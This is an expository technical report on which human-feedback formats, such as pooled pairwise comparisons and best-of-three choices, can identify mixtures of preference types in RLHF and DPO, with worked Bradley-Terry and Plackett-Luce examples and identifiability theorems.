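# Which feedback formats can identify a mixture of human preference types

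## Preference types, mixtures and what it means to identify them

Preference learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human judgements about which of several outputs is better. To turn a language model into an assistant, developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to give responses like the preferred ones. People disagree in these judgements, and one way to model this is to treat the population as a *mixture* of a small number of *preference types*. Each type has a share of the population, and everyone of one type answers according to the same preference model. Whether someone can work out the types and their shares from the recorded answers alone depends heavily on the *feedback format*, which covers what a person sees, what kind of answer they may give, and whether the record links several answers to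 one person or pools everyone's answers.

The difficulty already appears with a single pair of responses. Suppose that half of all answers favour A and half favour B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that produce this record. In the first, everybody is alike and answers each time as if tossing a coin. In the second, half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the interface has only two buttons, so people click at random. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, give different people different responses in the second, and consider asking a further question to reveal the hidden ties in the third. The part of disagreement that comes from stable differences between people, rather than one person's inconsistency, is called *persistent disagreement*,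 and preference types are meant to explain it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard training pipeline has no place for types. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts these numbers until they account for the recorded choices as well as possible, on the assumption that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ with probability

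$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model $\pi$ to give responses that earn a high reward without drifting too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It maximises the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\beta$ controls how strongly drift is penalised. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the original procedure as a loop in which the developer collects comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, fits the reward model to them, trains on the learnt reward, and starts again.

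Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. The maximisation problem above has a known solution, and *TODO* (2024), a paper on comparisons that allow ties, gives the algebra. If $\pi^*$ is the best possible language model for a reward $r$, then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two responses to the same prompt, that last term cancels. The developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the comparison formula and train on the choices directly.

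Either way, one function $r$ represents everybody. If 70 of 100 people pick the shorter of two responses, the fitted gap in reward is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. The gap is the same whether 70 people always pick the shorter response and 30 always pick the longer one, or all 100 pick the shorter one 70% of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a single reward function cannot always summarise annotators who want different things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that annotators differ in expertise, attention and consistency as well as in values, so a "type" in a fitted mixture could turn out to be the careless annotators. One remedy is to model the types explicitly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each human type $i$ its own reward function $r_i$ and keeps the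 comparison formula within each type.

### Random utility, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce

The comparison formula belongs to a much older family from economics, *random utility models*, in which each person draws a utility for every response and picks or ranks by it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the formal version, in which a utility function $u$ is drawn from some probability distribution, and a person chooses $c$ from a set $C$ with the probability that $u(c)\ge u(b)$ for every $b$ in $C$. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, traces the approach to Block and Marschak (1960) and distinguishes an individual reading, in which one person's preferences vary with some hidden state, from a population reading, in which the randomness comes from differences between people. A mixture can include both, with lasting differences between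 the types and temporary variation within each.

The Bradley-Terry model is the member of this family that covers pairs. Each response $i$ has a positive weight $w_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}.$$

Setting $w_i=e^{r_i}$ gives back the reward-model formula. The Plackett-Luce model extends the same rule to whole rankings, with the next place always going to one of the remaining responses in proportion to its weight:

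$$P(i_1\succ i_2\succ\dots\succ i_m)=\frac{w_{i_1}}{w_{i_1}+\dots+w_{i_m}}\times\frac{w_{i_2}}{w_{i_2}+\dots+w_{i_m}}\times\dots\times\frac{w_{i_{m-1}}}{w_{i_{m-1}}+w_{i_m}}.$$

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, describe a ranking as the order in which balls are drawn from an opaque bag, with one ball for each response. At each draw, a ball's chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total weight still in the bag. Only the ratios between weights matter, so they can be scaled to sum to one. Each weight is then the probability that its response comes first, and $m$ responses have $m-1$ free weights. If a person sees only some of the responses and names the best, the probability of their choice is the weight of that response divided by the total weight of the responses shown.

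A small case, with numbers from Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, shows the arithmetic. There are four responses, A to D. Type 1 is a fifth of the population and has weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Type 2 is the other four fifths and has weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. A type 1 person gives the ranking B-C-D-A with probability

$$\frac{0.2}{1}\times\frac{0.3}{0.8}\times\frac{0.4}{0.5}=0.06,$$

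and the same calculation for type 2 gives 0.045. A person picked at random from the whole population gives it with probability $0.2\times0.06+0.8\times0.045=0.048$. Other kinds of answer work the same way.

| Answer | Type 1 | Type 2 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| C beats A in a pair | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.630 |
| C is best of A, B and C | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.443 |
| D first, C second out of four | 0.200 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
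| Full ranking B-C-D-A | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.048 |

The right-hand column is all that an observer of the population could ever estimate from such answers, if nothing else about the people is on record. In general a mixture of $k$ types with shares $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ produces each answer with probability

$$P(\text{answer})=\alpha_1P_1(\text{answer})+\dots+\alpha_kP_k(\text{answer}).$$

Each of the $k$ types has $m-1$ free weights, and the shares add $k-1$ more because they sum to one. The total is $k(m-1)+(k-1)=km-1$ unknowns, or seven in the example.

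The types may be recoverable because a mixture of Plackett-Luce types is usually not itself a Plackett-Luce model. Within one type, the odds between two responses stay the same whatever other responses are available. In the example population, the odds shift slightly. C is 1.70 times as likely as A to win when only those two are compared (0.63 against 0.37), but 1.67 times as likely to come first out of all four (0.30 against 0.18). A method for finding types has to rely on small differences like this one.

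### Identifiability

A mixture model is *identifiable* under a given feedback format if no two different mixtures produce the same distribution of answers. This definition assumes unlimited data. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that the exact probability of every answer is known, as if from an infinite sample, and ask whether only one set of parameters fits those probabilities. The definition does not cover how many answers a real study would need or how long the computation would take.

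The four-response example shows that a model can be identifiable even when a few thousand people are far too few to estimate it. A population of a single type with weights 0.18, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.32, the averages of the two types' weights, matches the mixture on how often each response comes first. Both populations also produce the ranking B-C-D-A with probability 0.048. But the probability that D comes first and C second is 0.1429 in the mixture and 0.1412 in the single type, so an infinite sample of rankings would distinguish them. It takes about 173,000 rankings for that gap to reach twice the standard error of the observed frequency, although an analyst who also used the other frequencies would need fewer.

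When two mixtures produce exactly the same distribution of responses, collecting more data does not help distinguish them. Zhao and Xia note that no estimation method can then be consistent, meaning that none is sure to approach the truth as the sample grows. For pooled binary comparisons, Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test meant to decide between two such populations will be wrong at least half the time on one of them, which is no better than chance. Their argument carries over to every format, since the data are statistically identical in both cases.

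Whether a mixture can be identified depends on assumptions about people as well as on the feedback format. Lin reports that random utility with no restriction on preferences is in general not identifiable, a point that goes back to Fishburn (1998). Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) restored identifiability for choices between lotteries by assuming that everyone maximises expected utility. Lin relaxes that assumption to weighted expected utility, a slightly richer model, and shows that identifiability still holds for lotteries over three prizes but fails for four or more. A model with few parameters can therefore fail to be identifiable even if it looks close to one that is.

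Swapping the labels of two types doesn't change the population, so statisticians ignore this *label switching* when they define identifiability. Zhao and colleagues also require that all types differ and that every share is positive. Otherwise, splitting a type into two identical ones, or adding a type with zero share and arbitrary weights, would count as a new mixture.

A model is *strictly* identifiable if every mixture in it has a distribution of answers that no other mixture shares. It is *generically* identifiable if this holds except on a set of parameter values with measure zero. A line on a sheet of paper is such a set, because a point chosen at random on the sheet almost surely misses it. Zhang and colleagues construct infinitely many exceptions for ranking mixtures but regard them as pathological cases that one might assume away in practice. This is reasonable if the parameters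 have no special structure, but less so for populations with exact symmetries, such as a type that likes several responses equally well, because exceptions tend to occur in symmetric cases. The theorem also covers populations close to an exception, but identifying them takes very large samples.

### What a fitted mixture proves

Researchers usually fit mixtures with *expectation-maximization* (EM). It starts from provisional weights and shares. The expectation step computes the probability that each person belongs to each type, given that person's answers. Someone in the example who ranked B-C-D-A would belong to type 1 with probability $0.2\times0.06/0.048=0.25$. The maximization step re-estimates the weights and shares, counting that person as a quarter type 1 and three quarters type 2. The algorithm alternates the two steps until the estimates stop changing appreciably. The result is at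 least a local maximum of the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under the model. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), recent extensions of DPO use EM-style procedures to infer hidden types and train a separate policy for each.

EM returns types even when the data cannot determine them, and nothing in the output looks odd. The likelihood depends on a mixture only through the distribution of answers it produces, so two mixtures with the same distribution have the same likelihood on every dataset anyone could collect. The starting values determine which of them EM returns.

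An election study shows how persuasive the output can be. Irish voters rank candidates, and five people stood for president in 1997. Gormley and Murphy (2007), in *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, fitted mixtures to an exit poll of 2,498 voters. They tried up to ten types and chose the number with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A slightly more general ranking model did a little better on this poll, but they reported Plackett-Luce types for all the polls of the campaign so that readers could compare the results. The exit poll gave four types, which they call voting blocs.

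| Bloc | Share | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The blocs make political sense. Mary McAleese won, Mary Banotti was the candidate of the main opposition party, and the large third bloc ranks McAleese first and Banotti second. The fourth favours Rosemary Scallon, a conservative independent whose campaign had gone well. Earlier polls are also consistent with this reading, showing one bloc in September, then two, three and four as the campaign intensified.

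Zhao and colleagues later showed that mixtures of four Plackett-Luce types over five candidates are not strictly identifiable, and their guarantee of generic identifiability starts only at six candidates. A different set of blocs, with different shares, might therefore fit the same ballots equally well, and they asked for an argument that the published blocs are the only ones that do. They did not produce a rival set, and their theorem shows that some mixtures of this size can be matched by another, but not whether this one can. The Irish blocs may be correct, but the quality of the fit is not evidence that they are.

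The usual checks would not have revealed whether a different set of four blocs fit the data equally well. Four blocs over five candidates have $4\times5-1=19$ unknowns, while the 120 possible full rankings give 119 independent frequencies, which looks like ample information. A different set of four blocs with the same likelihood would get the same BIC. Gormley and Murphy's standard errors measure how sharply the likelihood falls near their estimates, so a second solution elsewhere in the parameter space would not change them.

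The number of blocs also depended on the information used in the fit. A model fitted only to the rankings from a poll taken four weeks before the vote gave two blocs, one of them a catch-all in which every candidate has equal weight. In *A mixture of experts model for rank data*, Gormley and Murphy (2008) let a voter's chance of belonging to each bloc depend on age and satisfaction with the government, and found four blocs in the same poll. They suggest that the catch-all had been absorbing smaller blocs. This is another reason to treat a fitted number of types as a product of both the model and the data, though it is not a failure of identifiability, since the second model used more information.

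### Two test populations

This report tests each feedback format on the same two small populations. Each population consists of two types of equal size. Everyone has a fixed ranking of four responses, from best to worst, and answers according to it without noise.

| | One half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A-B-C-D | B-A-D-C |
| Population 2 | A-B-D-C | B-A-C-D |

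Fixed rankings are an extreme case of the models above. If each Plackett-Luce weight is 100 times the next largest, a type produces its most likely ranking about 97% of the time, and larger ratios bring that figure arbitrarily close to 100%.

Suppose a user has asked about mixing two medicines. Responses A and B answer the question, A briefly and B at length. Responses C and D decline to answer, C briefly and D with a long explanation. Everyone in both populations prefers an answer to a refusal. In population 1, half the people want both answers and refusals to be short, and the other half want both to be long. In population 2, half want short answers but long refusals, and the other half want long answers but short refusals. If a developer knows that a user prefers A to B, and the model must decline that user's next request, it should decline briefly in population 1 and explain itself in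 population 2.

This pair of populations can show that a format fails to identify preference types in general, but it cannot show that a format succeeds. If both populations produce the same distribution of answers under a format, that format cannot distinguish two mixtures that call for different behaviour. If the distributions differ, the format distinguishes this pair, but a theorem is needed to show that it distinguishes all the others.

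## One pairwise comparison per person

In the simplest and most common format, each person sees two responses, picks one, and does not appear in the records again. The developer pools everyone's picks. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) describes one binary choice from each of an unlimited number of users as close to real-world conditions. However many picks are pooled, they give only one number for each pair of responses, the share of people who choose the first over the second. For $m$ responses there are $m(m-1)/2$ such numbers, so four responses give six.

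The two test populations agree on all six. The table gives the percentage of people who choose the first response in each pair.

| Comparison | A-B-C-D | B-A-D-C | Population 1 | A-B-D-C | B-A-C-D | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 100 | 0 | **50** | 100 | 0 | **50** |
| A over C | 100 | 100 | **100** | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| A over D | 100 | 100 | **100** | 100 | 100 | **100** |
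| B over C | 100 | 100 | **100** | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| B over D | 100 | 100 | **100** | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| C over D | 100 | 0 | **50** | 0 | 100 | **50** |

The populations differ only in whether the people who like short answers also like short refusals. To find out, a developer would need someone who has compared both A with B and C with D, but each person in this format makes only one comparison. The developer can learn that users split evenly over the length of refusals, but not which refusal to give a user who prefers short answers.

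Any mixture of the two populations also gives the same six percentages, whatever share $q$ of the people comes from population 1. So does a population with no types, where everybody prefers answers to refusals and chooses between long and short at random, with equal probability. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so a population of people with fixed rankings has 23 independent shares, which six percentages cannot determine.

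### The mirror example

Fixed rankings are an extreme case, and one might hope that noisy choices carry more information. Chidambaram and colleagues give an example in which they carry none. A person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its attributes,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\cdot\psi(x,y),$$

where $\psi(x,y)$ lists the attributes of response $y$ to prompt $x$, such as relevance, informativeness and style, and $\beta$ lists how much the person values each one. Half the people have the weights $\beta$. The other half have $-\beta$, so they dislike whatever the first half likes, and equally strongly.

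Take any two responses and let $d$ be the difference between their attributes. Someone in the first half chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\beta\cdot d)$, and someone in the second half with probability $\sigma(-\beta\cdot d)$. Since $\sigma(-t)=1-\sigma(t)$, the population as a whole chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta\cdot d)+\tfrac12\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta\cdot d)\big)=\tfrac12 .$$

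Every comparison splits 50-50 on every prompt, and the published proof ends with this calculation. The population is non-identifiable because any value of $\beta$ would give the same split. Swapping $\beta$ with $-\beta$ only relabels the two halves, but doubling $\beta$ gives a more sharply divided population with the same comparison data, and setting it to zero gives a population of people with no preference, also with the same data.

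Suppose that $\beta\cdot d=3$ for a pair in which the first response is more cautious. Half the people then choose the first response about 95% of the time, and the other half choose it about 5% of the time. A reward model trained on their pooled choices still learns a flat reward.

### Why opposite preferences cancel

The perfect 50-50 split makes the mirror example look like a special case. The cancellation behind it is general, and it also affects populations whose comparisons come out lopsided. Let $f(\beta)$ be the density of people with weights $\beta$. The share who choose the first response when the attributes differ by $d$ is

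$$P(d)=\int \sigma(\beta\cdot d)\,f(\beta)\,d\beta .$$

Write the logistic curve as $\sigma(t)=\tfrac12+h(t)$. The remainder $h$ is an *odd* function, meaning that $h(-t)=-h(t)$. Any density also splits into an odd part and an *even* part, which is the same at $\beta$ and $-\beta$:

$$f^-(\beta)=\frac{f(\beta)-f(-\beta)}{2},\qquad f^+(\beta)=\frac{f(\beta)+f(-\beta)}{2}.$$

In the integral of $h(\beta\cdot d)\,f^+(\beta)$, the contribution at each $\beta$ cancels the contribution at $-\beta$. What remains is

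$$P(d)=\frac12+\int h(\beta\cdot d)\,f^-(\beta)\,d\beta .$$

Pooled comparisons therefore depend only on the difference between the density at $\beta$ and the density at $-\beta$. Every frequency stays the same if we add equal shares of the population at both points and, to keep the total at one, remove the same amount elsewhere, also split equally between opposite points.

For example, a population that is 60% $\beta$ and 40% $-\beta$ chooses the first response with probability $0.6\,\sigma+0.4\,(1-\sigma)=0.4+0.2\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ stands for $\sigma(\beta\cdot d)$. Three quite different populations have this same formula.

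| Population | People with $\beta$ | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Divided over caution | 60% | 40% have $-\beta$ |
| Mostly indifferent | 20% | 80% have no preference |
| Divided over something else | 20% | 40% have $\gamma$, 40% have $-\gamma$ |

The weights $\gamma$ in the last row can apply to any attribute, such as political tone. A developer who sees a mild overall preference for caution cannot tell whether a large minority objects to caution, most people are indifferent to it, or people disagree about politics. The number of types also differs between the rows.

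The derivation uses only the symmetry $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$, so another symmetric noise curve would not help. Econometricians met the same problem in models of consumer choice. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, study people who choose an option whenever $\beta\cdot d\ge0$, with the random part of the choice included in $\beta$. Only the direction of $\beta$ then matters, so they represent each person as a point on a sphere. Each choice frequency is the share of people in one half of that sphere, and the even part of the density contributes the same constant to every half. Gautier and Le Pennec (2011), in *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model*, prove that only the even part is lost in this model, because data with attribute differences in every direction determine the odd part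 uniquely.

### A preference that everyone shares

Extra knowledge about people can make up for the missing even part. Gautier and Kitamura describe a condition from Ichimura and Thompson (1998) that requires everyone's weights to lie in the same half of the sphere. The usual way to satisfy it is to include an attribute whose weight has the same sign for everyone. Economists often use price, assuming that nobody prefers to pay more for the same thing.

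The condition works because it rules out opposites. If some people have weights $\beta$, nobody can have $-\beta$, since they would disagree about the shared attribute. At every point where people exist, $f^-$ is then exactly half of $f$, and at the opposite point it is negative. Gautier and Kitamura recover the whole density by doubling the odd part where it is positive and discarding the rest:

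$$f(\beta)=2f^-(\beta)\quad\text{where } f^-(\beta)>0,\qquad f(\beta)=0\quad\text{elsewhere}.$$

The analyst need not know in advance which attribute people agree on. Gautier and Kitamura also note that the condition is testable. If everyone lies in one half of the sphere, the differences $f(\beta)-f(-\beta)$, summed over that half, total exactly one, and anyone in the other half lowers the total. In the 60/40 population the total is only 0.2. Gautier and Le Pennec give a more practical sign, which is that the condition implies everyone agrees on some comparison, or on a limit of comparisons.

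Everybody in the test populations prefers an answer to a refusal, so both populations satisfy the common-sign condition, but pooled pairs still fail to distinguish them. Ichimura and Thompson's result also requires the attribute differences to range over the whole space, and responses A, B, C and D are not varied enough for that. Two of these responses differ in both answer length and refusal length only when one is an answer and the other a refusal, and then everybody chooses the answer regardless of length.

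A richer comparison would separate the two populations. Suppose a user asks two questions and the model must decline one of them. The first response answers briefly and declines briefly, while the second does both at length and is slightly less helpful. Let the first response's extra help be worth 1 to everybody, and each preference about length add or subtract 1. In population 1, half the people value the first response at $1+1+1=3$ relative to the second, and the other half at $1-1-1=-1$, so the first response wins 50% of the time. In population 2, the two preferences about length cancel within each person, so everyone values the first response at 1 and it wins every time.

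Real response sets will rarely meet the full requirement, because it excludes attributes that are bounded or have only a few levels, and most attributes of a text are like that. Even when the requirement holds, estimation is difficult because small errors in the choice frequencies can produce large errors in the density. Gautier and Le Pennec calculate how strongly pooling smooths out fine detail. If ten weights describe each person, pooling weakens a detail about 100,000 times more when the detail is ten times finer.

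Gautier and Le Pennec also relax the condition. They require only that $f(\beta)$ and $f(-\beta)$ are never both positive, so that no group has an exact opposite in the population. Three groups whose weights point in directions 120 degrees apart satisfy this, although no attribute's weight has the same sign in all three. The mixture can still be identified when two groups have opposite weights on one attribute, provided that their weights are not exact opposites overall.

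### Two types over five responses

These results allow any distribution of weights. A developer who assumes a small number of Bradley-Terry types has much less to identify, and pairs can then be enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types over at least five responses is generically identifiable from pooled comparisons alone, even if the shares are unknown. The problem had been open for some time, and earlier proofs for two types, such as the one in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (Tang, 2020), also used choices from sets of three or more.

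Pooled pairwise comparisons can contain traces of different types. Within one Bradley-Terry type, odds multiply, so if A and B are evenly matched and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must also beat C by 3 to 1, or 75% of the time. Now suppose there are two types of equal size, one with weights 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C, and the other with weights 1, 3 and 1. In the pooled data, A and B are still evenly matched and B still beats C 75% of the time, but A beats C only 70% of the time, so no single Bradley-Terry type fits all three pairs.

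| Comparison | Type 1 | Type 2 | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| B over C | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A over C | 90% | 50% | 70% |

A beats C only 70% of the time, so no single Bradley-Terry type fits. More responses give more of these discrepancies, and the theorem shows that five responses are usually enough to identify both types from them.

Counting gives a first check. Pairs provide $m(m-1)/2$ frequencies, and a mixture of $k$ types has $km-1$ unknowns. The frequencies are at least as numerous as the unknowns only if

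$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\ge km-1,$$

which for two or more types means $m\ge 2k+1$. At that minimum there is always exactly one frequency to spare.

| Types | Fewest responses | Frequencies | Unknowns | Generic identifiability from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 | Proved |
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 20 | Open |
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 35 | Open |
| 5 | 11 | 55 | 54 | Open |

With fewer responses, identification fails for almost every mixture. Two types over four responses have seven unknowns and only six frequencies, so a typical mixture lies on a curve of mixtures that all produce the same frequencies. Having at least as many frequencies as unknowns does not guarantee identification, because some equations may be redundant and a system of polynomial equations can have several separate solutions.

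The proof by Zhang and colleagues deals with both possibilities. For five responses, they fix the weight of the first response at 1 in each type, which leaves eight weights and one share. Each of the ten pairs gives one equation,

$$F_{ij}=\frac{\alpha\,u_i}{u_i+u_j}+\frac{(1-\alpha)\,v_i}{v_i+v_j},$$

where $F_{ij}$ is the observed frequency with which $i$ beats $j$, $u$ and $v$ are the weights of the two types, and $\alpha$ is the share of the first. Multiplying out the fractions turns these into polynomial equations. They always have at least two solutions, the true mixture and the same mixture with its labels swapped, and the task is to rule out a third.

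Solving the system for every possible mixture is infeasible, so Zhang and colleagues prove that one well-chosen test case is enough. They compute a *Gröbner basis*, a standard form for polynomial systems that does roughly what Gaussian elimination does for linear ones, and exclude the parameter values that make any of its coefficients zero, a set of measure zero. Outside this set, the number of solutions at one point is an upper limit for almost every other point. The test case has weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one type and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other, with a share of 0.3 for the first type. The algebra program Magma finds exactly two solutions there, so almost every mixture has exactly two.

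The result extends to larger sets of responses by induction. Once the weights for the first $n-1$ responses are known, each comparison with the new response gives an equation in the new response's two weights and their product. Combining these equations eliminates the product and leaves a linear system, which has a unique solution except on a set of measure zero.

Counting equations and unknowns cannot replace this work, because the count does not reveal solutions that the model rules out. In a variant with known shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the multiplied-out equations have three solutions. Two of them give zero weight to four of the five responses in one type, which the model does not allow, so only one is valid.

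Nobody appears to have proved a corresponding theorem for three or more types. Zhang and colleagues say that their method applies in principle, but they leave this case for future work. The 2026 survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* treats their theorem as closing one long-standing gap and adds that many more remain open. The obstacle may be partly computational. Three types already require 21 equations in 20 unknowns before any auxiliary variables, and Zhang and colleagues expect software to manage the check only when the system is not too large.

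### How both results can be true

The positive theorem is consistent with the mirror example and with a theorem by Zhao and Xia, which implies that pairs alone do not strictly identify a mixture of two or more types. Zhang and colleagues prove only generic identifiability, which leaves out a set of populations of measure zero. Both negative results rely on populations with exact symmetries, which belong to that set.

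Zhao and Xia use types that single out one response and are indifferent among all the others. In pairwise comparisons, such a type is described by one number, the probability that the special response beats another. If half the people choose it 90% of the time and the other half 50%, the pooled figure is 70%, the same as if the two halves chose it 80% and 60% of the time. Comparisons between any two of the other responses are ties, so adding more responses provides no further information.

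Zhang and colleagues include a mirror example with two populations, each made up of two types of equal size. The types have weights $(t,t,1,1,\dots)$ and $(1/t,1/t,1,1,\dots)$ in one population, and $(t,1/t,1,1,\dots)$ and $(1/t,t,1,1,\dots)$ in the other. Every comparison in both populations is 50-50. With $t$ above 1, people who like the first response also like the second in one population but dislike it in the other, which is the same ambiguity as in the test populations. For five responses, the two types in a mirror population must have equal shares and reciprocal weights. This leaves only four of the nine parameters free, so mirror populations are a very small part of all two-type mixtures.

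Whether the exceptions matter depends on whether everyone of a given type has exactly the same weights. Bradley-Terry types assume this, and two sets of weights drawn at random are almost never exact opposites. But real members of a group differ a little, and once weights vary within each group, the density can easily be positive at both $\beta$ and $-\beta$. A small change in the parameters does not remove this overlap. Suppose that weights on a single attribute follow a normal distribution whose mean is one standard deviation above zero. About 32% of the population then forms a balanced group, which could be replaced by any other balanced group without changing the probabilities of any comparison. With a mean three standard deviations above zero, the share is about 0.3%.

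The positive theorem also depends on the exact form of the Bradley-Terry noise. If each response in the test populations has 100 times the weight of the next one in a type's ranking, C now beats A about once in 10,000 comparisons in population 1 and once in 200 in population 2, where half the people rank C directly below A. The noisy populations can therefore be told apart, although four responses are too few to identify either one. If the worse answer had a million times the weight of the better refusal, the rates would fall to about one in 100 million and one in two million. Ordinary misclicks would be far more common, so an analyst would have to know the misclick rate almost perfectly to tell which population had produced the data.

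A good two-type fit does not show that there are two types, because the theorem also assumes the number of types. It rules out any other two-type mixture that fits, but not other kinds of population. Over five responses, for example, a three-type mixture has 14 unknowns, and there are still only ten frequencies to determine them.

The theorem therefore gives developers weak support for inferring types from pooled pairwise comparisons. It shows that these comparisons usually contain enough information to identify the types if people follow the model exactly and the number of types is known. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that people should choose among three responses instead of two.

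### What pairs do determine

Pooled comparisons still determine the pair frequencies, meaning the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call these probabilities the *conditional preference distribution*. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, they ask what a standard reward model learns about it.

A single reward function can represent the distribution if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds between any two responses equal the ratio of their numbers. The A, B and C example broke this multiplication rule, but the test populations satisfy it. A single type with equal weights for A and B and equal, much smaller weights for C and D can match the populations' frequencies as closely as one likes, so a perfect Bradley-Terry fit is not evidence that everyone has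 the same preferences.

A poor fit doesn't prove that types exist either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the rule holds whenever the winning and losing responses are independent given the prompt, and that any frequencies that obey the rule could have arisen this way. They warn that the model may fail when someone produced the winning response by editing the losing one. An analyst could mistake that effect of data collection for disagreement between people.

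When no single reward function fits, training finds the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the true pair probabilities to the fitted ones. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so changing which pairs are shown can change the learned reward even when nobody's preferences have changed.

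In the A, B and C example, people are evenly split between A and B. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best single model predicts that A beats B about 48% of the time. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the prediction depends mainly on how often A and B each beat C. A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, so the model predicts that A beats B only about 44% of the time. A developer would conclude that B is the better response, even though people are evenly split and each type has a clear favourite.

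Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory with simulated comparisons among 16 items. They trained one model on data that followed Bradley-Terry and another on data altered to violate it without changing the closest reward function. With 131,072 comparisons, both models came close to that reward function. The average error in the predicted pair probabilities was 0.028 with the Bradley-Terry data and 0.066 with the altered data. More data would shrink the first error towards zero but would not remove the part of the second error caused by misfit.

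They also studied how quickly a model learns. It learns faster when the gaps in reward between responses are large and when *connectivity* is high, meaning that the compared pairs cover the differences that matter at test time. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP reached 78.4% accuracy and the one trained on HH-RLHF reached 74.0%. The HH-RLHF model had learnt larger reward gaps, but SHP's connectivity to the test set was more than four times as high. Better coverage gives a more accurate picture of the pooled preferences, but several sets of types can still be compatible with those preferences.

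A model can also fit pooled preferences well but predict individuals' preferences poorly. *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), an ICML position paper, simulates two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes and fits one Bradley-Terry model to their pooled choices. The fitted weights are almost zero. The model's mean squared error is 0.008 on the pooled preferences but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group, which means its predicted choice probability for a typical person is off by about 25 percentage points. In a second simulation, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rises from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups' preferences diverge.

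These simulations show the harm of fitting one type to a population with two, but they do not establish the paper's more general claim that pooled pairs cannot identify conflicting groups, whatever the sample size. Directly opposed groups are close to the mirror case, but the theorem by Zhang and colleagues covers almost all other pairs of Bradley-Terry types, including most that conflict. The paper's practical proposal, which does not depend on the general claim, is for researchers to disclose the composition of the groups, report the preferences inferred within each one, measure how much the data leave undetermined, and show how the results change with the assumed mixture. The last check is especially useful for pooled pairs, because two analysts with the same data can assume different mixtures and both obtain a perfect fit.

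## Choosing the best of three or more responses

In a best-of-$s$ choice, a person sees $s$ responses to the same prompt and names only the best one. Each person still answers once, and the developer still pools the answers. A third response matters because opposite preferences cancel exactly when people compare two responses, but still affect the pooled answers when they choose among three.

Suppose half the people give three responses the rewards 2, 0 and −2, and the other half reverse them. This is the mirror example again, so every pair splits 50-50. When all three responses appear together, a person in either half chooses the middle one with probability

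$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{2}+e^{0}+e^{-2}}\approx 0.12 .$$

When half of a population ranks three responses in one order and the other half ranks them in reverse, the share of people who choose the middle response shows how strongly the halves disagree. That share is 24% if the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and 5% if they are 3, 0 and −3. People with no preference would choose the middle response 33% of the time. Pairwise comparisons split 50-50 in all three cases.

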